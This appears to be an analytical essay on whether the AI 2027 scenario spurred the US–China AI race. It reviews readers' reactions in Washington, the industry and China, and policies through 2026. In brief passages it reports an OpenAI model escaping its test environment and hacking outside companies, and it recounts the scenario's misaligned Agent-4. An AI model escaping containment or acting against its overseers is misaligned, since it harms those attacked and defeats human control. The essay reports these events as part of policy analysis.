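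In his 2026 interviews, Kokotajlo did not claim that Plan A was likely. He, Rodriguez and Cox discussed odds of 5–20%, and he thought there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. He called this playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considered every alternative worse. By August he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%, after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July and hacked outsiders. He had also cut his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. Combining the 18% estimate with the 15% risk of catastrophe gives about a 15% chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe.

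He defended the effort on other grounds. He told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen. He told Alexander that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician says America must gut safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask whether doing so would lead to a better outcome than Plan A.

Kokotajlo also cited a historical precedent for rivals working together. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to being enemies before they became allies in the Second World War. Their staffs then coordinated constantly, even while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He expects an AI deal to look more like that, with hundreds of officials in regular contact, than like a treaty that the two sides sign and then carry out separately. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the wartime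 allies had an enemy who was already attacking them. Both governments would have to fear misaligned AI as much as they feared Germany, ideally before it had done comparable damage.

Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to people who say that America or China would never agree to a deal. The reply is flippant but relevant to the objection, because a widespread belief that a deal is impossible would help make it impossible. The plan's authors could strengthen that belief by giving a deal low odds. To avoid this, they would have to exaggerate the odds, and then nobody could trust their forecasts.

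Some readers also had trouble separating the authors' hopes from their predictions. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that scenarios blend description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team agreed that events would never follow the plan exactly, but defended planning as useful anyway. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, pointed another critic to a supplement that sorts the realistic parts from the aspirational ones, which helps, though this clarification is again outside the story.

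### Still a race with China

The most serious criticism came from Richard Ngo, a researcher who had helped improve the plan before publication. He thought the team was still reinforcing the idea of a race with China. As Kokotajlo described Ngo's argument to Lawfare, it might be better to reject that idea and tell officials that this is not really a race, because nobody who loses control of their AI has won.

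Kokotajlo and Larsen answered that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race. The team wanted to start from what those officials believe and show them a way out. Mowshowitz, who has long disliked talk of a race, agreed that officials would dismiss a plan that ignored the distrust between the United States and China. A commentator called Poplicola made the opposite complaint to Ngo's, saying the plan did not take American hostility to China seriously enough.

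This is a reasonable way to talk to someone who already believes in the race. It is riskier with readers who don't, and AI 2027 had already reached many of them. The list of five plans carries a similar risk. An official who accepts the account of the race but thinks a treaty is hopeless will find Plan B, whose possible methods include sabotage and missile strikes, listed next to Plan A.

Kokotajlo conceded more to Ngo than he had to Huang. He told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that", though he still thought that people who believed in a race should follow the team's recommendations. He also regretted that in AI 2040, Congress passes a few modest laws but nothing seriously slows American companies until China has agreed to a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because this would make a deal more likely.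 He also told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too.

If he is right, an American slowdown would shrink the lead much less than advocates of racing fear. This is one of the best arguments against racing that any of the authors has made, but he made it in interviews after the scenario came out.

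## How did readers in Washington, the AI industry and China take the story?

Kokotajlo and Larsen told Ngo that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race. AI 2027 could still have strengthened or weakened that view, and its readers' reactions are the most direct evidence available of its effect.

Most of the public reactions to AI 2027 are mentions, which show little more than that the speaker has come across it. The few readers who said it taught them to hurry, or to seek a deal, did connect it with the race, but they could usually have learned the same lesson elsewhere. Only a changed decision would show that the scenario made somebody race.

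### The Vice President and "the paper"

The most powerful known reader is JD Vance. In May 2025 he gave a long interview in Rome to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist whose previous podcast guest had been Kokotajlo. Much of the interview was about immigration and trade. AI came up because the new Pope, Leo XIV, whom Vance had spoken to that day, had said he was thinking about how the Church should respond to it.

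In Metacast's transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat asks Vance whether AI will cause an economic revolution during the Trump administration, and how much he worries about the harm it might do. Vance is relaxed about the economy. He says that people once expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, and that America now has more tellers than it had then. He expects AI to let truck drivers get more sleep. When Douthat points out that this assumes a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agrees.

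He worried more about teenagers coming to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world with "no cybersecurity", where nobody could be sure their bank account was safe. He had not listened to the podcast, but he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Vance never named AI 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he "appeared to reference" it, while Axios states as fact that he read it. Axios is almost certainly right, because Kokotajlo had gone on the podcast to discuss AI 2027.

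Douthat's last question about AI was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of a catastrophe like the one in the *Terminator* films. Douthat brought up the arms race himself. Vance replied that he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he hoped the Pope would provide it.

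### Fear of China, or interest in a pause?

Gyges cited this answer as proof that readers would miss the warning in AI 2027. Gyges wrote that the story had "failed completely" if it was meant to make the White House's point man on AI take a pause seriously.

A commenter called this uncharitable. American policymakers had spent more than a decade on great-power competition, the commenter argued, and their usual reaction to any new technology was that America must beat China to it. They mostly thought about AI as they did about drones, not as a race to superintelligence. The commenter considered it a big accomplishment for a single piece of writing to get a Vice President with that background to discuss a pause without dismissing it. The reply was that if you make policymakers choose between pausing and keeping up with China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100", and that anyone who wanted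 to turn politicians against regulation would present the choice that way.

Both sides of this exchange assume that AI 2027 influenced Vance, but there is little sign of that in the transcript. In the story, AI takes over much of office work within about two years. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to offer bank tellers as a guide to what comes next, as Vance did. He also mentioned the paper right after saying "I'm worried about this stuff", before either man had brought China into the discussion of AI. If he was connecting the paper with anything, it was with worry about AI, but he may only have meant that he knew who Douthat was talking about.

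Vance had talked about China more confidently a few days earlier, in an interview with the radio host Glenn Beck that The Glenn Beck Program places just before Vance's trip to Rome. According to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vance told Beck that America was probably one or two years ahead in AI, but that "six months is a lifetime" in this field. He said that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge, and he compared falling behind to taking muskets into battle against modern rifles. He also said he didn't want to copy Europe's regulations.

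This is a case for racing, and the high value Vance puts on a short lead resembles AI 2027. He never said when he read the story, so he may have read it by then. But his examples were accurate missiles and better weapons, not machines that do their own research, and he could have got them all from an ordinary defence briefing. His answer to Douthat sounds less certain, but that doesn't show that he changed his mind, because Beck had asked whether America was winning and Douthat had asked whether it could stop.

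Vance told Douthat he didn't know whether China would hold back too, which is some evidence that he saw the race as an assurance game, where the best choice depends on what the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, he wouldn't have needed to know. His answer is consistent with being willing to accept a pause if inspectors could check that China was pausing, but it is equally consistent with looking for a polite way to say no.

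He also seemed more afraid of Chinese AI than of AI in general, although the American AI is just as deadly in the race ending of AI 2027. This combination of beliefs is the most likely to encourage racing, because it keeps the story's claim about power and drops most of its warning. But a single spoken sentence is weak evidence of what anyone believes. This one supports the conclusion that Vance had read AI 2027, was worried about AI and saw China as the main obstacle to a pause, but it doesn't show that AI 2027 was the reason he saw China that way.

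### Two races in one hearing

Members of Congress were discussing superintelligence within three months of the story's publication. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard from Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the advocacy group AI Policy Network. Beall (2025) said America was in two races. One was a familiar contest with China for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which he called unprecedented and harder to understand. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who summarised Beall as saying that the second race sets "humanity against time" because any country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it.

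Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, drew a different lesson. MeriTalk reports that he told Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and "set the rules for the rest of the world".

Torres's remark is very close to AI 2027's claim about power, without the warning about misalignment. Beall's testimony combines the claim with the warning and gives a reason for restraint. Neither passage mentions AI 2027, so the hearing shows that both views were circulating in Washington that summer but not where they came from.

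The same is true of the belief that very powerful AI is close. At another hearing, which Defense One (2025) covered in September, the economist Samuel Hammond said that current trends suggested Ray Kurzweil had been right to predict human-level AI by 2029. The forecast by Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, has been a popular topic at Silicon Valley parties for more than two decades. The mood at the hearing was gloomy, especially when people discussed China. An official could have left worried about a date only two years later than AI 2027's without having read the story.

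### An adviser who felt misled

Sriram Krishnan, a former technology executive and venture capitalist, advises the White House on AI policy. He is one of the few officials whose view of the AI race and reaction to AI 2027 are both public, and the two are not very consistent.

Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he said the administration's race with China covers chips, models and applications, and that the goal is for most of the world to use American ones. A country could win this race without building superintelligence, but it could never win permanently, because customers can change suppliers. The race in AI 2027 ends when one competitor's AI becomes powerful enough to overpower everyone else's. If he had taken his idea of the race from the story, he would probably have described winning it differently.

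Krishnan reacted to the story when Kokotajlo said publicly that he now expected the most powerful systems later than he had before. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims about AI, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the news annoyed Krishnan, who felt that the authors had sold him something false. Marcus was delighted to agree with him.

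Some of Krishnan's annoyance rested on a misunderstanding that the title invites. A member of the team wrote online that the scenario was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027", and that the website had said so clearly. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the later dates contained substantial errors. The team moved the dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out after AI 2040.

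Still, the complaint is better evidence of the story's reach than a passing mention would be. Krishnan knew AI 2027 well enough to care that its authors had changed their minds, and he would hardly have felt misled if he had never taken the forecast seriously. But the complaint doesn't show what he did, or wanted to do, while he believed the earlier dates. He might have wanted to hurry because China could build advanced AI by 2027, or he might equally have felt some pressure to accept safety rules and resented it afterwards.

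Whichever is true, the episode may have damaged the authors' credibility. An official who thinks they raised a false alarm has a reason to discount their next warning, and in their next publication they asked his government to slow down and let Chinese inspectors into American datacentres. If he did discount it, AI 2027 would have contributed to the race by making one adviser less willing to listen to people who wanted to stop it, without persuading anyone to race.

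Marcus sees a much larger influence. He writes that, as far as he can tell, the White House takes its cues from popular technology podcasts, that their hosts were "all in on AI 2027", and that many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington's. He concludes that America built its national AI policy around an imminent breakthrough that was never going to happen. He gives no example of a talking point that reached the White House this way, and he has a grievance against the podcasts, which he says refused to let him reply. His account is also hard to reconcile with Krishnan's, because a policy of getting the world to buy American chips and software makes sense even if superintelligence is decades away.

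### Marcus on fear and racing

Marcus made his main criticism earlier, in the weeks after Vance's interview. He thought Congress had done almost nothing about the risks of AI except pass a law on fake pornography, and he was glad that somebody was trying to frighten people into acting. But he argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the project was probably "speeding up that very arms race" its authors wanted to slow down.

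Marcus describes two ways this could happen. First, a gripping story by outsiders with good credentials makes it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to persuade investors that human-level AI is near, which is how they raise enormous sums. The companies then have more money and political power to race with. Second, a story that relies so heavily on conflict between America and China confirms the worst suspicions of hawks in both countries, who then give more support to the companies that move fastest and less to work on making AI controllable. He adds that frightening everyone about superintelligence makes it seem inevitable and achievable only by today's companies. Huang had complained of inevitability too, but Marcus also names who would gain from it.

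Marcus's argument about money depends on his belief that the alarm is false. He doubted that reliable AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and he thought the rest of the story depended on a series of unlikely events. To illustrate, he assumed eight such events, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied the probabilities to get about four in 100 billion.

Marcus multiplies correctly, but his assumptions are very weak. He treats the eight events as independent, whereas in the story each one makes the next more likely, because better AI helps to build better AI. If each had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. His doubts about AI agents also now look mistaken, since agents took off in early 2026, roughly when AI 2027 had said they would. An investor who believed the story in 2025 may have made a sound judgement about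 where the technology was going. An accurate forecast can still bring money into a race, but the progress itself would soon have attracted the investors, so AI 2027 would at most have brought them in a little earlier.

Marcus's argument about hawks would hold even if every forecast in the story were accurate, because it depends on how Americans and Chinese see each other. He describes a plausible way the story could do harm but doesn't show that it did, since he gives no example of a hawk in either country who became more hawkish after reading it.

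Marcus complains that AI 2027 never even considers working with China. But American diplomats in the story think about what a treaty might look like, and in the race ending, which is the one he discusses, the Chinese leader offers large concessions for a mutual pause. Marcus is right that nobody in the story tries the kind of cooperation he favours, a huge international project on safer AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Yet he read AI 2027 closely enough to criticise it section by section and still came away with the impression that cooperation was missing, so a busy official would probably notice even less of it.

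### Inside the companies

AI 2027 appeared in the same week as President Trump's sweeping tariffs on imports. An article on SayIt, an online archive in Taiwan, claims that people inside Silicon Valley's largest companies and the leading AI laboratories talked about the story even more than the tariffs. This may well be true, as some of them could recognise their own employer in OpenBrain. But people also talk about stories they find ridiculous, so the claim doesn't show that they took this one seriously.

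Most of the laboratory staff the authors spoke to before publishing didn't expect to need to slow down, so a company that kept the same speed after April 2025 was doing what its staff already expected. To show that AI 2027 sped up the race, somebody would have to find a company that went faster than it had planned.

The story is more likely to have influenced investors, because AI companies have to persuade them. Gyges argued that OpenAI might need investors to believe something like AI 2027. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion, and in 2025 it was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges thought ordinary sales growth would not have justified these sums, but a machine that could soon do most office work might. Kokotajlo himself expected companies to use the story in their pitches. These are good reasons to suspect that the story was useful to the companies, but neither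 Gyges nor Marcus names an investor who says it changed a decision.

Such an investor might exist but not want to say so, and the same problem affects nearly all the evidence about readers. An executive who brought forward a training run after reading AI 2027 would be foolish to announce it. An official who became more hawkish would rather cite an intelligence report than an online story. But people who want a slowdown have good reason to mention AI 2027 by name. Counting public citations could therefore overstate how much the story encouraged restraint.

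Critics may distort the picture in the opposite direction. Marcus and Gyges wrote at length because they thought the story was doing harm, while indifferent readers wrote nothing. Vance's reading became public only by chance, because he spoke with a columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo. The few readers whose opinions anyone can quote are therefore not a representative sample of the story's audience.

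### The story without China

Marcus argues that AI 2027 helps hawks in both the US and China. For that to happen in China, readers there need to have come across the part about the race, and many of the earliest ones did not. Researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions to the story, concentrating on 4–7 April 2025, and analysed nine pieces. Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, commented on the researchers' work.

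The most prominent piece was an article by Xinzhiyuan ("New Intelligence Era"). It appeared on the messaging service WeChat less than a day after the story's launch, and then on the financial site Sina Finance and the news outlet The Paper. Its headline announced a doomsday timeline in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027. The article's timeline has eight entries, none of which mentions China. It leaves out mid-2026, when the Chinese government in the story commits itself to AI, and the theft of Agent-2. It does keep the danger, with a last entry that gives people only a few months to keep control of their future.

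Other writers and video makers treated the race in very different ways:

| Piece | What happened to the race | Known audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Xinzhiyuan's article** | Left out | Not known |
| **Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site** | Discussed openly, often with anger | 155,480 views |
| **Walkthrough on Bilibili, a video site** | Mostly kept, but without the race ending | 105 views |
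| **Podcast excerpt on Bilibili** | Cut | 844 views |
| **Post on Weibo, a social network** | Mentioned briefly | Not known |
| **Liu Wei's personal blog** | Kept, but without the slowdown ending | Not known |
| **Post on Juejin, a site for programmers** | Kept | 24 views |
| **Post on Tencent News** | Left out, apart from a joke | One like |
| **Post on the blog Yumiok** | Left out | Not known |

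The oddest version is the podcast excerpt, which is the first 46 minutes of Kokotajlo and Alexander's three-hour conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, with Chinese subtitles. Viewers heard why AI might soon improve itself extremely fast and how powerful it could become, but the excerpt stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. Xinzhiyuan's readers at least learned about the danger of misalignment, which gives them some reason to want restraint.

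Some writers found ways to include the story's politics. The author on Juejin labelled the whole story science fiction, then discussed the theft of an American model, Taiwan and how competition pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. Liu Wei wrote about Chinese spies stealing the model, but called China "East Big". On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang responded to the line about China waking up to AI in 2026 by asking whether it hadn't already done so.

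Nobody outside knows whether the writer, an editor, the publisher or an official decided to remove China from Xinzhiyuan's timeline. AI 2027 contains much that a cautious Chinese editor would avoid, including a Chinese AI that betrays its own government. But the website still opened in China without special software, so the researchers thought that most of the writers had probably censored themselves. They also suggested watching for changes, since Beijing might start to block foreign forecasts like this one more consistently if it came to regard superintelligence as a matter of national security. They acknowledged that one edited article from the first week is very little evidence for such a judgement.

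The Zhihu thread is the best evidence of what Chinese readers thought of the race in AI 2027, because it had by far the largest known audience and many contributors seem to have read the English original. Contributors often complained that the authors were biased against China and had cast it as the villain. Some suspected that the story was meant to influence American policy, and others called it semi-science fiction. One took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. A few wanted the Chinese government to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States.

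These last comments are the closest the early Chinese coverage comes to a hawkish lesson. They concern Taiwan and American hostility more than how fast China should build AI, but they still work against cooperation in the assurance game, because a reader who thinks the Americans have written a story about defeating China will expect less restraint from them.

### Can half the readers start a race?

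A story could contribute to a race between two countries even if people in only one of them read it. If AI 2027 persuaded Washington to hurry, Beijing could react to the new datacentres, tighter chip controls and speeches about dominance without anyone there having read the scenario. In Merton's example of two countries preparing for war, each side responds to the other's weapons, regardless of which first heard the rumour of war.

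The Chinese editing could weaken the effect of knowing that the other side has read the story too. In the earlier example, American officials who didn't believe AI 2027 raced anyway, because a one-in-five chance that it would frighten China into racing cut their estimate of the chance that China would hold back from 0.75 to 0.60. If they learned that many Chinese readers were getting a version without the race, they might lower that one-in-five chance to one in twenty. Their estimate would then be about 0.71, which is above the threshold of two-thirds, so they would hold back as well.

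This result is less reassuring because the Chinese readers who matter most are officials, who don't depend on Sina Finance for their information. They could open the English website like anyone else in China, and they have staff to translate it. The version that the Chinese public saw is therefore very weak evidence of how Beijing took the story.

Chinese officials sometimes respond publicly to American essays about AI, as the commerce ministry did when Amodei proposed a slowdown. But the ministry had a much better reason to reply to him than to a story, because he heads a leading AI company and his essay called for specific action against China.

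Later signs of Chinese interest in very powerful AI are hard to connect with AI 2027. By September 2025, according to Defense One, state-run Chinese media were increasingly taking up forecasts of human-level AI by 2029. That date came from Ray Kurzweil, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had helped popularise it.

In the scenario, China's leaders fully commit to the race by mid-2026. That April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were working on everything from chips to applications, but that building artificial general intelligence was still not their goal. If he is right, AI 2027 had not drawn Beijing into a race for superintelligence a year after it came out.

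## How much of the race can be traced to the story?

The AI race was under way before AI 2027 was published in April 2025, so tracing any part of the race to the story means finding decisions that the story changed. A draft that officials rewrote after reading the story would be good evidence, and so would a participant's account of how it affected a decision. Without either, an investigator can check whether the same people were planning the same thing before publication, and whether the decision contains anything they were unlikely to have found elsewhere.

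The timing of a statement is not enough to show that AI 2027 influenced it. Alexandr Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. On 9 April 2025, six days after AI 2027 came out, he told a House committee what the United States had to do to "stay ahead of China" in AI (Wang, 2025). But he had already told Donald Trump much the same thing in January, in a full-page newspaper advertisement.

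### The race before the story

Technology companies were using the race as an argument against regulation by 2018, according to Transformer. That year, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Defence contractors also cited the race when selling AI to the armed forces. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had pressed for an increase, and both won large contracts.

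In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration announced broad export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build supercomputers.

Transformer writes that one motive for the 2022 export controls was the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would dominate the others for good. In the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials cite Chinese weapons, military planning, surveillance and China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but don't mention general intelligence. They also don't list model weights, which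 Transformer says the controls covered. Transformer's case for the unstated motive rests largely on the careers of the people involved, one of whom had researched existential risk at Oxford. Their careers are suggestive evidence, since officials seldom publish all their reasons, but they aren't proof. Whatever the motive, the controls came two and a half years before AI 2027.

Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that artificial general intelligence was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage. AI 2027 relies on all three, but Leopold Aschenbrenner had already worked them out in detail in 2024.

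In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner illustrated a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition whose technology was 20–30 years ahead destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost 292 people. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as great an advantage as the coalition's. If AI research sped up fast enough, a few months might be enough. He thought the leader could probably find and destroy even a rival's nuclear submarines. He expected China to compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing American algorithms or model weights. He thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break it.

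Nearly every reason to race in AI 2027 is also in Aschenbrenner's essay. He argued openly that "the United States must win", a view that AI 2027 mostly leaves to its characters. Like Kokotajlo, he feared a close race. A country with a two-year lead could spend some of it on safety, he argued, but one with a two-month lead, like OpenBrain's, would have "no margin at all".

An official body had also explicitly endorsed a race more than four months before AI 2027. In November 2024, all 12 members of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority. One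 of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and that the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch.

Wang's advertisement followed in January 2025. Its slogan was that America must win "the AI war", but the letter it linked to, on Scale AI's website, is more businesslike. Wang wanted the government to spend more on computing power and data, prepare its agencies for AI by 2027 and produce cheaper energy. He also asked for standards for testing the most advanced models. He claimed, without giving a source, that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He never mentioned superintelligence, but he complained that the government was neglecting data, which his company sells. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang was responding to a new White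 House that planned to support AI aggressively and was asking the industry for advice. Wang may have believed what he wrote, but he also had a commercial reason to buy the advertisement.

Companies had also learned that the argument worked against safety rules. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill.

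AI 2027 borrowed from this debate as well as adding to it. Jon Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, scorns predictions of superintelligence and thinks companies and defence contractors use them to sell things. Yet he wrote in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) that the story's fears were "more widely shared in the defense intellectual community". If he is right, many defence officials would have found their own worries in AI 2027, told unusually well. The story could have strengthened those worries, but it didn't introduce them.

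### Who wrote the AI Action Plan, and when

The most important American statement about the race since April 2025 is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, ten weeks before AI 2027 appeared, and officials prepared it over 180 days, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. His order already called for America to keep its dominance in AI. The public had until 15 March to comment, Just Security reports.

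More than 10,000 comments arrived. In its comment, OpenAI mentioned China over 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked for help with electricity and construction, and Anthropic wanted another 50 gigawatts of power for the industry by 2027. These requests adequately explain one of the finished plan's three main parts, which is about building datacentres and the power supply to run them.

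Dean Ball, who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He had done most of the research before he joined the White House. By late April his draft was about 75% similar to the published plan, and he spent the next two and a half months negotiating with government agencies. AI 2027 had come out less than four weeks before that draft. A persuasive story could have changed some passages in that time, but it could hardly have supplied the strategy. Ball describes the President's objective simply as achieving American dominance in AI, and he never mentions AI 2027 in the interview.

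The plan doesn't mention AI 2027, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence either. This is not strong evidence that the story had no influence on it, because of how Ball chose his words. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that he had written both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same people slightly later, when they would take very powerful AI more seriously and, he hoped, read the plan in a new way. He may therefore have had superintelligence in mind and left the word out.

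One recommendation supports that reading. The plan asks the Defense Department to arrange priority access to private computing power in case of a national emergency. A reader of AI 2027 might think of the White House's plan to take other companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. But the podcast's own summary calls this line "Leopold Aschenbrenner-flavored", and never mentions AI 2027. Other parts of the plan that resemble the story also have earlier sources:

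| In the Action Plan | Similar event in AI 2027 | Where the idea appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning a race for global dominance** | Both governments try to gain a decisive advantage | Trump's January 2025 order |
| **Priority military access to computing power** | The White House plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' datacentres | Aschenbrenner's essay and the USCC's call for a priority rating |
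| **Datacentres that can resist foreign governments' hackers** | China steals Agent-2 | Aschenbrenner's essay |
| **Government tests of the most advanced models** | OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned | Wang's letter to Trump |

The passage closest to the story's warning says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes research on understanding and controlling AI because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Several months before AI 2027 came out, Ball also published a proposal for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously.

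In the month the plan appeared, the administration lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Someone persuaded by AI 2027 would have found this hard to defend, because computing power largely decides who wins in the story. Nvidia had lobbied against export controls, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, the President's adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. These arguments make sense only to someone who doesn't expect the first superintelligence to settle everything.

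### After the plan

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* finds that most of the plan's 103 recommendations show some progress. Ball is harsher and considers his own list 30–40% complete, but he credits the government with real advances in nuclear energy, connecting datacentres to the electricity grid and military use of AI.

The plan is the obvious cause of these programmes, though some have earlier origins. In September 2025, the Department of Energy invited proposals for AI datacentres on land at the Idaho National Laboratory. The Biden administration had already issued an order on using federal land for AI, which Trump's officials rescinded while keeping part of the idea. Datacentres' need for land and electricity was clear without a story about superintelligence.

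The lobbying also continued. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", an argument close to the one made against California's bill a year earlier. Kokotajlo thought that without AI 2027, companies would find other excuses for hurrying, and the California campaign shows they already had one.

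### The moves towards restraint in 2026

AI 2027 doesn't deserve blame for every policy that resembles its race, or credit for every policy that resembles its warning. Several American and British proposals in 2026 were more cautious than anything in the Action Plan, and each has at least one plausible cause besides the story.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order was mainly about cyberattacks, which AI models had become good at. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that models with frightening cyber abilities had arrived roughly when he expected them. He objected that intelligence agencies would be testing models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose.

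That same month, Lawfare reports, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Ball thought that the government had real security worries but understood little about frontier AI, and that politics also played a part. The official explanation kept changing until it settled on Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean telecoms company access.

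The June order may also involve little restraint. An agency that sees a model a month early can delay its release, but the developer can keep using the model to build the next one, as OpenBrain does with models it keeps from the public. The government may also want early access so that it can use the model itself. An official persuaded by AI 2027 would probably worry more about how companies use their models internally than about when customers get them.

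OpenAI's model gave a stronger reason for caution in July, when it escaped from its test environment and hacked another company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Trump that nobody could have asked for "a clearer warning shot". The incident can't explain the June order, which came first, but it could explain much of what followed. Officials could also act on it more easily than on a forecast, because they could ask a real company what had gone wrong.

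On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That position matches Kokotajlo's, and people at OpenAI certainly knew his argument, because his team had given a talk there. But AI 2027 had been public for almost 20 months before the proposal, and two other events were more recent. OpenAI's model had hacked another company four months earlier, and Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. We could credit the story only if we knew that it had changed Altman's or Brockman's mind when these events had not.

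Brockman's part in the proposal shows that one person can push both for and against the race. His political fund campaigns on the danger of falling behind China, while his proposal would hold every participating company back. The two are compatible if he thinks OpenAI can safely slow down only when its rivals do, as a player in an assurance game would. Limits that apply to everyone would also protect his company's position.

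Anthropic's reply on 4 December is the easiest of these moves to explain, because it answered OpenAI's proposal directly. OpenAI had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it.

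The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his appeal on the same day as OpenAI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and accidents. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

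This is the central idea of AI 2027's plot, so Burnham's appeal resembles the story more closely than the June order does. But by then OpenAI had published its own timetable for building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, so Burnham could have learned about self-improving AI from a company trying to build it. So far, the only evidence for crediting AI 2027 with his appeal is the resemblance, and a resemblance was not enough to blame it for the Action Plan.

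### What would have happened without it?

Perhaps nothing would have been different without the story. This is the most likely answer for federal policy in 2025, because Trump had ordered the Action Plan, companies had sent in their requests and Ball had done most of his research before he could have read the story. If this also holds for other decisions, budgets and construction schedules should show no change starting at publication, and officials who read the story should have behaved much like colleagues who didn't.

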